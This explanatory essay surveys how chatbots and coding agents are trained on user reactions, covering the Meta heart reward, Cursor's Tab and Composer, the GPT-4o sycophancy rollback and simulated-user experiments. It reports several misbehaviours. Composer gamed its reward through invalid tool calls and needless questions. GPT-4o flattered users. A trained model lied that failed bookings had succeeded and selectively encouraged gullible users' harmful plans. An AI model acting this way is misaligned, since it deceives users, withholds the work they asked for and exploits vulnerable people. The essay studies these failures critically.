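Chang and colleagues tried to infer preferences from how people read. They recorded mouse positions and used webcams to estimate where people were looking, about ten times a second. The data cover 1,336 multi-turn question-and-answer tasks by 59 people. Each person chose a topic, asked at least three questions about it, and either rated one answer at a time or compared two side by side.

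The 59 participants were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They wrote their own questions, but worked from a list of topics, had to spend at least 90 seconds on the conversation, and knew they would have to judge the answers. Someone fixing a backup, by contrast, reads to fix it, and might stop halfway through a good answer because they had found the command they needed.

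The workers tended to read further into the answers they preferred. Their mouse movements tended to follow their eye movements on long answers, because they had to scroll, but the two were only weakly related on short ones. A reward model given only the text correctly predicted 55% of the 695 side-by-side choices, little better than guessing. A model that also used reading behaviour, such as the time spent on each answer, predicted 64%.

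The 64% accuracy is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on. With every feature included, accuracy was 60.7%. That still suggests that reading behaviour contains information about preferences, but the gain is closer to five points than nine.

They then used the predicted preferences to tune eight small language models. An AI judge scored answers from 1 to 10, and tuning on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12. Predictions that included mouse movements raised it by 0.35, but adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19. Tuning on the workers' stated choices raised it by only 0.11. It would be surprising if guesses about people's preferences were better than their own answers, and the comparison isn't fair, because the predictions came with confidence levels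 that allowed a different training method.

Such a reward model also can't score an answer until somebody has read it. It can label pairs that users have already seen, but during reinforcement learning, people would have to read each new batch of answers.

### Who agrees to be recorded?

Chang and colleagues had their participants' consent and an ethics board's approval, but they warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse and even eye movements without asking. People who click thumbs-down mean to give the company feedback. Few people think of pausing over a paragraph as giving feedback, so they can hardly decide whether to disclose what it reveals.

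The same applies to conversations. Someone who works with ChatGPT users' prompts told Cox that they didn't think users would imagine a contractor analysing what they had written. An opt-out setting lets people refuse, but only those who know what it covers can make an informed choice. It also gives no choice to third parties, such as a friend whose message about their divorce a user pastes into the chat.

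WildChat made the exchange more explicit by giving people free access to GPT models in return for their chat logs. This also affected who took part, since people who could pay for a private account, or whose employers forbade sharing, had good reason to stay away.

Opt-outs can have a similar effect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users mostly ask about illness or debt, and half of them refuse to let the company train on their conversations, compared with a tenth of the other 800. The first group then makes up 100 of the 820 remaining users, or 12% instead of 20%. The company could count each of the 100 as 1.8 people to restore the balance, but it would need to know how many people in each group had refused, which may mean analysing the conversations of those who did. Weighting also works only if the people in each group who agreed resemble those who refused. If the people with the most serious debts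 are the most likely to refuse, the model will learn mainly from people with milder problems.

None of this justifies taking the data without permission. A company could invite a random sample of users, explain what it will record and pay them. Some will decline, and the rest will know they are being observed. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback if they know a model will learn from it. But users may also become more guarded, and leave out the detail about the debt that would have shown why the answer was wrong.

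## How are conversations and edits turned into training data?

A company that has permission to use a conversation still doesn't have a preference label. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells a chatbot to answer with YES or NO and asks whether water is wet. The chatbot replies, "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only."

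Even when a user's complaint makes it clear what went wrong, the log contains only one answer, and a preference label compares two. A developer can have a model write a second answer, have a reward model choose between new answers, or use the complaint to identify which words in the original answer caused the problem. If the user edits the answer instead of complaining, the edited text is the second answer.

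### Finding the complaints

A company first has to find messages like this one among many ordinary follow-ups. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) used a language model to copy out any words that contained feedback from conversations in LMSYS, the Chatbot Arena dataset. The prompt described five types of feedback: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and saying how to fix it, pointing out an error without saying how to fix it, asking for clarification, and praise. "I said YES or NO only" fits the first two about equally well.

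The team tested the prompt on conversations in which one researcher had found 101 pieces of feedback. The model flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were right. It missed 42% of the feedback, and 57% of what it flagged was wrong, though the researchers consider many of these cases debatable. When a looser prompt asked for any text that showed how satisfied the user was, the model flagged 693 passages and none matched, often because it had picked out the user's original request. On the full dataset, the five-type prompt yielded about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with roughly 15 complaints for every piece of praise.

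The easiest way to use this material is to train on the answers unchanged. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first fine-tuned models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human annotator preferred the largest tuned model's answers to the original model's 77% of the time. But the original had only been pre-trained, so almost any examples of chat would have improved it. When the team trained it on random chats instead, GPT-4 preferred the result to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised answers. The difference was four points when judged by one reward model and six when judged by another. Selecting praised answers helped slightly, but most of the improvement came from training on any chats at all.

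The team then added complaints to the training data and gained a few more points. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only single answers marked as good or bad. KTO would make the whole answer "YES, water is wet." less likely, including the "YES", although the user objected only to the rest. Liu and colleagues got mixed results with this approach in their own study of LMSYS and WildChat. Training on WildChat feedback raised one model's score on MT-Bench from 3.1 to 5.1, while training on LMSYS feedback lowered another's score on WildBench from 26.0 to 21.3.

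### Writing the missing answer

KTO also doesn't use what the user asked for, which can be the most useful part of a complaint. In their later experiment with planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied how much the simulated user said. Full explanations helped most, but a strong model's repair rate rose from 86% to 90% even when the user said only that something was wrong, and to 93% when the user pointed out the problem.

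*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the content of complaints to build ordinary preference pairs from WildChat. GPT-4o checks each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. It then summarises what the dissatisfied user wanted, which for the water question might be "give only the word requested", and answers the original request again with this summary as an instruction. It is also instructed to be safe, in case the user wanted something harmful. The new answer becomes the preferred one, and the answer that drew the complaint the rejected one.

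This produced 20,281 pairs. Shi and colleagues also made versions in which the model they wanted to train wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without.

Since the user never sees the new answer, the label is only correct if the model interpreted the complaint correctly and followed its own summary. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o check samples of 500 pairs against the summaries. The answer labeled as preferred won more than 70% of the time when GPT-4o had written it, but only about half the time when a smaller model had. They discarded the smaller models' failed pairs and kept all of GPT-4o's. By that check, up to 30% of the GPT-4o pairs have no clear winner or are labeled with the wrong one.

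Shi and colleagues compared WildFeedback with UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come entirely from GPT-4. To make the comparison fair, they had the same models write new answers to UltraFeedback's prompts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate of Phi 3, a small model, rose from 24.3% to 34.9% with WildFeedback and to 32.5% with UltraFeedback. They report a consistent advantage for WildFeedback, but another model, Qwen 2, did slightly better with UltraFeedback when GPT-4o wrote the answers (40.6% against 39.4%). Across three models and two versions of the data, the difference ranged from 1.2 points in UltraFeedback's favour to 4.3 in WildFeedback's. The datasets also have different prompts, so some of the advantage may come from the questions WildChat users asked rather than from their complaints.

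### Having the model revise its own answer

Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In the first of two versions, the model being trained rewrites the failed answer. Its prompt contains the conversation, the old answer and the user's follow-up, along with instructions to stay safe, to avoid mentioning the feedback, and to make the answer much longer only if the user wants that. For the water question, it should write "YES". DPO then trains the model to prefer "YES" to "YES, water is wet."

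The prompt also contains a persona, which is a list of up to five points about how the user likes to be answered. A language model infers these points from the user's past messages. For example, the persona of a user who often asks for short answers might include "prefers brief, direct answers". With the persona in the prompt, the model being trained can learn to give one user a single word and another a paragraph.

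Jin and colleagues didn't want to train on ChatGPT's text, so they kept the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were training, write new replies. As a result, the users' complaints refer to answers that have been replaced. If Llama had answered the water question with a plain "YES", the user's objection would still follow it, and the model would have to correct an answer that was already right. A company that trained a model on its own recent logs wouldn't have this problem, so the experiment may understate how well the method can work.

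The team then filters the data. It scores both answers with an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, given the persona, and discards any rewrite that scores below the original. It also discards examples whose rejected answer has a length below 1,878, on the theory that poor prompts get short answers. "YES, water is wet." is far too short in either characters or words, so this filter would remove the conversation. That is a strange result for a method that learns from ignored instructions, since users often ask for short answers.

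Without the filters, the method barely worked. Jin and colleagues report gains of 2.5 points on their own user-based test and 3.3 on standard benchmarks, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 with filtering. They conclude that human interaction data are noisy and need quality control. But filtering means that the reward model strongly influences which complaints are used for training. If a user notices an error that the reward model can't detect, the correction may score below the original, and the filter will remove one of the most valuable examples.

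### Scoring answers against the user's history

The second version of RLHI doesn't need the user to complain, so it can also use conversations that end after one answer. The model writes 64 answers to a request, Athene-RM-8B scores each one based on the user's persona, and the model trains on the best and worst answers as a pair. For a user whose persona includes "prefers brief, direct answers", a plain "YES" should score higher than a sentence about water.

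Jin and colleagues compared both versions with the same procedures without the information from users. In one comparison, the model rewrote its answers without seeing the old answer or the follow-up. In the other, the reward model scored answers without a persona. The table shows win rates or scores out of 100:

| Training | User-based test | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
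| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the follow-up | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the follow-up | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Scores without the persona | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Scores with the persona | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 77.9% with a persona and 77.0% without one, so almost all of the improvement came from training against Athene-RM-8B on WildChat's prompts. The persona's small effect isn't surprising, because the benchmark's questions don't come from particular users. Without the length adjustment, the persona raised the win rate from 73.3% to 83.4%, which suggests that it mostly made answers longer. In a sample of 5,000 users, the team's analysis had classed 50% as preferring expansive answers and 36% as preferring concise ones.

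Information from users helped more on the user-based test, by 5.7 points for rewrites and 3.4 for scores. For this test, Jin and colleagues held back the last five conversations of 100 WildChat users. They gave OpenAI's model o3 a summary of each user's earlier conversations and had it judge whether that person would prefer the trained model's answer or ChatGPT's original one. Giving the trained model the persona when it answered, as well as in training, raised its overall win rate with rewrites to 54.9% but slightly lowered its score for following instructions, from 45.5% to 44.5%. Telling a model that a user likes thorough answers may make it more likely to add obvious statements such as "water is wet".

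Using complaints to write new answers had helped Liu and colleagues' models on MT-Bench but not on WildBench, where scores could fall sharply. Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 51.7 on WildBench when trained on new answers written without the WildChat complaints and 31.8 when trained on answers written with them. One explanation they offer is that WildBench's requests are clear and detailed, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely. They also didn't filter the new answers with a reward model or include a persona, so their result doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues'. Their result does suggest that a new answer can suit the person who complained and still be a poor training example for answering other people.

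Variety among users also helped. A model that Jin and colleagues trained on conversations from 1,268 people did better on the user-based test than one they trained on the same amount of data from only 10.

The team had no suitable logs for mathematical reasoning, so it simulated the users. It took 10,000 faulty solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. The simulated user pointed to the first wrong step with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", and the model rewrote the solution. Training on these pairs of faulty and rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The gains extended to science questions, although the training data contained only mathematics.

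This is good evidence that a model can learn from a hint about where an error lies, without being given the right answer. But the hints came from annotators who had checked the solutions step by step, and most people who ask a chatbot for help with a proof couldn't find the first wrong step. The experiment also compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so it doesn't show how much the model would have improved by rewriting the solutions without hints.

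### Comparing the answer's probability before and after the reply

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid writing a second answer. Their method, called self-distillation, starts from the observation that a chatbot can usually correct itself once the user has complained. The model reads the same conversation twice, the second time with the user's later message added to the prompt as guidance. Each time, it calculates how probable it finds each token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer the user actually received. The training signal for token i is

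A_i = ln [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, y_i is the token, y_<i is the part of the answer before it, and o is the user's reply. The signal is positive if knowing the reply makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. These invented probabilities show how it could work for the water question:

| Token | Without the reply | With the reply | A_i |
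|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 80% | 90% | 0.12 |
| comma | 50% | 2% | −3.22 |
| water | 90% | 60% | −0.41 |

Training makes each token more or less likely in proportion to its signal. The comma has by far the strongest negative signal, so it becomes less likely and stopping after "YES" becomes more likely. The signal for "water" is weaker because a phrase like that has to follow the comma. KTO would have penalised "YES" along with the rest of the response, while self-distillation slightly reinforces it.

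If the model wrote the answer itself, the average of A_i over the tokens it could have chosen at that point is

−KL(π(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π(· | x, o, y_<i))

So raising this average moves the model's first answer towards the one it would have generated if it had been given the user's reply in advance. The method also doesn't need to classify messages as complaints. In one of the paper's examples, a user gets a draft email and then asks for the product of 27 and 4. The question is unrelated to the email, so it barely changes the probabilities and the model learns almost nothing from it.

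Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, the signal for a whole answer is on average

r(x, y) − ln Z(x, y)

where r is the answer's value to the user. They assume that users choose replies according to how rewarding they are, and that the model updates on a reply as Bayes' rule prescribes. They interpret the result as implicitly maximising the user's reward. But Z also depends on the answer. If an answer is worth 5 to the user whatever they type next, then ln Z is 5 and the signal is zero, the same as for an answer worth 1. The method can learn only from differences in value that affect what people write back, so it has no way to credit an answer that satisfied someone who then moved on to another subject.

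### What self-distillation achieved

The main experiment used about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, without its rewritten answers. The table shows the results for two models:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B before | After | Qwen3-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
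| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 |

Scores on IFEval, the benchmark most relevant to the water question, improved slightly. Two versions of another model, Olmo 3, improved by 0.4 points or less. The smaller Qwen model got worse at hard prompts, which are mostly mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the signal is weaker or less stable when a model isn't good at interpreting follow-ups.

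WildFeedback contains only conversations in which GPT-4o had found feedback. Training on random WildChat conversations instead still improved the larger model by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 0.6 on IFEval, but lowered its score on hard prompts by 0.6. So unfiltered data hurt self-distillation much less than it hurt RLHI's rewrites, though self-distillation also gained much less at its best. The two papers used different starting models, so these gains aren't directly comparable.

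To check whether the gains came from copying ChatGPT, the team trained the smaller model to imitate the logged answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, which rules out that explanation. They didn't test the method with replies taken from other conversations, which would have shown how much the results depend on what the user said.

Self-distillation also relies on the model responding sensibly to the user's reply. Suppose the user had written "Wrong, water isn't wet." Chatbots often give in to such objections. If this one does, "YES" becomes less likely when the prompt includes the reply, and training then makes "YES" less likely even when nobody has objected. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish benign feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest that the second prompt could include principles for interpreting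 feedback, but they didn't test this.

They also used the method to adapt a model to one person at a time. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers for beginners, the model beat its original version more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. When the user's preferences were reversed, the model adapted to the new ones. But Qwen3-8B both wrote the user's complaints and judged the results, with instructions to consider only style and ignore factual correctness. Real users rarely state one fixed preference after every answer, and most would also care whether the answer was correct.

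### Learning from edits

Suppose the chatbot's answer appears in a document, and the user deletes everything after "YES". RLHI and WildFeedback use a model to guess what the user wanted, but here the user has written the better answer. The two versions differ only where the user changed something, and a developer can train on them directly, with the edited text as the preferred answer and the draft as the rejected one.

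But a single edit doesn't show how widely the user's preference applies. The user may want one-word answers to all questions, to yes-or-no questions, or only in this document, perhaps because the answer has to fit in a narrow table column. The unedited parts are ambiguous too, since people often fix the worst sentence and tolerate the rest.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) presents PRELUDE, a framework that tries to infer a user's unstated preferences from their edits and uses what it infers to write later drafts. The underlying model doesn't change, so a wrong guess about one user can't affect the answers that others get, but what the system learns from one user doesn't help others either.

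An algorithm based on this framework, CIPHER, outperformed the alternatives on two interactive tasks. GPT-4 simulated the user in both, and the researchers left tests with people to future work. A simulated user edits according to a preference in its instructions, so there is always a preference for the algorithm to infer. A person may also edit because a colleague asked for a change or because they have thought of something new.

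### Who judged the new answers?

None of these experiments asked the people who had complained whether the new answers were better. Jin and colleagues came closest, but they recruited ten annotators instead of asking the original users. Each annotator compared answers at 50 points in WildChat conversations, and overall they preferred the two versions of RLHI to the model without RLHI training 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They didn't compare RLHI with training that ignored the users, so the results don't show whether the follow-ups or personas helped.

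The automated tests share assumptions with the training. In the user-based test for RLHI, o3 inferred each user's persona with the same prompt that produced the training personas. If that prompt turns one request for YES or NO into a general preference for terse answers, a model trained on the persona will be terse, and a judge that infers the same persona will rate it highly. The user may have wanted only that one answer to be short.

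In WildFeedback's similar test, GPT-4o summarises the user's complaint and then uses the summary as a checklist to judge new answers. Without the checklist, a Llama model trained on WildFeedback beat one trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost 38.8%. With the checklist, it won 50.8%. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 57% of such comparisons, not far below the 63% agreement between experts, but neither number measures agreement with the original users. Shi and colleagues chose test cases with common preferences because they wanted to measure what most users want. The test therefore gives little information about people with unusual preferences, whom annotators are also likely to miss.

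The AI judge that missed many corrections in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test with planted errors did even worse on real complaints. In 215 cases, a strong model addressed a complaint only because it could see it, and the judge preferred that answer in 34% of them. For a smaller model, the figure was 54% of 274 cases. The researchers suspect that the judge is swayed by style and misses the same problems that the model can't fix without help. The exact figures are doubtful because judgments about which answers had addressed a complaint were unreliable on real conversations. Still, a method could teach a model something that only users know without raising its score on an automated benchmark.

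A better offline test would train a second model on the same conversations with the users' replies shuffled, so that each complaint follows an answer given to someone else. If both models improved equally, the content of the complaints couldn't be the reason. A company could then invite the original users back, with their permission, to ask new questions and compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. This would still record only first impressions. To find out whether people keep using the answers, a company needs a live experiment, such as those run by Meta and by Cursor, which makes a code editor.

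## What happened when models were trained on users' reactions?

Meta, Cursor and OpenAI have each trained a product on its users' reactions and published an account of what happened. The data are private and nobody outside the companies has checked the accounts, but all three did report problems.

### Hearts at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned these hearts into a reward, a method they call RLUF. They chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to keep using the chatbot. When the share of replies a new user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down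 with 7% lower odds.

Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of replies. To get enough positive examples, Han and colleagues built a training set of a million replies in which 10% had hearts, and trained a small Llama model to predict which ones did. In pairs of new replies where only one had a heart, the model scored that one higher 85% of the time. This test is easier than it sounds because the two replies come from different conversations, and some conversations get hearts whatever the chatbot writes.

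Han and colleagues next ran a check closer to the model's purpose. They had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, averaged the predicted chance of a heart for each version, and compared these averages with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95. But none of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, and a score that predicts behaviour well can stop doing so once a policy is tuned to raise it.

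They then tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, both learned from annotators. The predicted chance of a heart had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
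| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to nearly 19%. Even that interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent and one user may have given many of the hearts. The larger gain is much too large to be due to chance.

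Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because reward scores have no natural zero. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer answers from the version without the heart reward about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52%. These losses are modest, but they don't fit the paper's claim that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", since the version with the 28% rise was the least helpful of the three.

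The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone or style. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely heart a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to counteract the low scores.

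People often use a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The tuned chatbots said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes wrote lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" when the user wasn't leaving. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it said goodbye each time. Han and colleagues saw this repetition only in that version, but even at the lower weight, "bye" was almost three times as common as in the original.

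They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. If a developer adds the rewards together, a useless reply can still score well by being warm enough. Requiring a minimum level of helpfulness would prevent that, though they haven't tested it.

### Hearts, replies and time spent

Another team at Meta relied much less on reactions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was engagement, which they measured as breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much people used them, counting only those who used them at all).

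Nie and colleagues found users' reactions noisy even after extensive filtering, so their main reward came from annotators. They tried to predict five reactions, including hearts, but kept only thumbs-up and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. They used these predictions to select training examples. The two Meta projects show that the choice of reaction matters a lot. Training on hearts rewarded the chatbot for ending a conversation, while training on whether the user wrote again rewards it for prolonging one. Neither reaction measures whether talking to the chatbot left the person better off.

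Nie and colleagues asked annotators to rank replies by how engaging they were, so the goal was still engagement. In week-long tests on real users, seven of the eight model versions released after the public launch increased both the breadth of engagement, by up to 8.8%, and its depth, by up to 19.4%.

Version 12 was the exception, with depth of engagement falling by 2.9%. Yet on prompts from users, the reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest figure for any release. On prompts from internal testers, it preferred them only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised the reward, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. They also blame heavy use of emojis, but that alone can't explain the drop, because emoji use had already spiked in version 11, which increased depth by 18.2%.

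### Accepted and rejected suggestions at Cursor

Programmers who use the code editor Cursor see suggestions from a model called Tab as they type, and press the Tab key to accept one. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

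0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns a reward of 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model therefore gets the highest reward by showing a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training algorithm's calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current model, so each update makes the old data unusable. After each update, Cursor releases the new version to users and collects their reactions for the next one. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

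The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 in the same amount of work, and reject 49 instead of 70. So Tab seems to have improved mainly by interrupting people less. That is useful to programmers, but it doesn't show that the accepted code got better.

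### Kept edits, and two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code to make the changes a user asks for. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it on a set of tests. In a live comparison, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

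These gains are small, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The new version was also 10.3% faster. People may complain less when they wait less, so the change in follow-ups may not mean the code improved.

Training also produced two kinds of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, which Composer has to write in a fixed format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls because they looked like useless data, so an invalid call could never receive a negative reward, while a real attempt at a hard task often did. If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the task has a 20% chance of success, a real attempt has an expected reward of −0.6. Training then makes real attempts less likely and unpenalised behaviour more likely. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the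 invalid calls in the data and counting them as failures.

The other problem was that Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward had no point at which another question became worse than an edit. Without a correction, the share of replies with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise that share, but it hasn't published the new formula.

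Both problems came from treating inaction as neutral. Tab's reward does this deliberately, which makes sense because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. It makes less sense for Composer, because someone who asks it to fix a bug and gets an unnecessary question is still waiting for the fix.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in simulated tests, because people trying to get work done will object. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. That is true by definition, but such a reward is hard to get. Both hacks left users without the work they had asked for, which people notice. But an edit that works today and leaves a security hole would draw no complaint and stay in the code.

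### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified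 the shift.

Changes that pass separate tests can together tip a model towards flattery, even if they don't interact. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point above a flattering one on the main reward, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 with any one change and by 0.2 with any two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights or the results of training without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem that data caused.

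### Why the tests favoured the release

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone. OpenAI gave the evaluations and the live test more weight than the testers' impressions, and released the model.

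The live test could hardly have settled the matter, because OpenAI says such tests look at thumbs, choices between two answers and patterns of use. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up by agreeing with people should do well on a test that counts thumbs-up. Meta's live test, which found that training on hearts produces more hearts, has the same weakness because it judged the model by the signal it was trained on.

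OpenAI spent the weekend watching how people used the update. Late on Sunday, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The old system prompt may have been part of the cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it, and that it included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". But Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, pointed out that OpenAI had also changed the model itself, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation. According to the newsletter, sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. The Chatbot Arena voters' preference for agreement is consistent with this.

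In passages that ziyunli quotes from a later *Wall Street Journal* article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), people involved in the training attribute much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some employees had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. If this is right, training was already pushing the model towards pleasing answers before the thumbs reward was added.

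### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when live tests look good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI later wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it had changed how it used feedback, but didn't explain how.

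OpenAI didn't give up on users' reactions. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked staff to make "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which cites the *Journal*. A part of the article reposted by Low (2025) describes Altman as believing that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and as now wanting its benefits, above all the increase in daily users that it had produced, according to internal dashboards.

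### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Companies don't know which of their users reward harmful answers, so these deployments can't show what happens when only a few do. Researchers can study this by simulating users and deciding how each one reacts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on such simulated reactions.

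Williams and colleagues used four settings. In one, users talked about a problem such as gambling or drinking as they would to a therapist. In the other three, they asked for help with a booking, advice about trying something risky, or an opinion on politics. A language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, used KTO to train the model that wrote the replies on them, and repeated the process with new conversations.

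At first, every simulated user could be won over by harmful behaviour. The original model had been safety-trained and rarely behaved badly, but it began behaving harmfully within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the tool always failed and users couldn't see the error. They gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted approval for selling medication stolen from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and described the theft as a kind of loan.

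Most real users wouldn't reward that, so Williams and colleagues next made only some of the therapy users gameable. These users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them, while the rest preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with a profile of the user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice.

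A small minority is enough because the model can treat people differently. If it had to give everyone the same reply, encouraging gambling would please 2% of users and displease the rest, and the average rating would fall. If it has a profile of each user, it can raise the ratings of the 2% without lowering anyone else's. The developer sees a slightly higher average and a sensible answer in nearly every conversation they read.

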